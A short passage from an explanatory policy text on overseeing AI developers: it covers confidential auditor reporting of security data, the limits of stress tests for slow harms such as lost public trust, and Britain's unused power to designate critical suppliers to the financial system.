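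Some of the most useful data is sensitive, so Carlucci and colleagues suggest that developers publish totals and give the details to an auditor in confidence, including how quickly staff respond to alerts and how many exceptions to the security rules have built up. This would help with failures inside a developer but do little for slow harms such as a loss of public trust. Those harms need long-term surveys, and a stress test can't easily represent them because there is no single shock to simulate.

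Regulators also need the power to act on what they find. In Britain, the Treasury can designate a company as a critical supplier to the financial system, which puts it under the regulators' direct oversight. The regulators published their final rules for such suppliers in November 2024, but according to Breeden, the Treasury had not designated any by April 2026.
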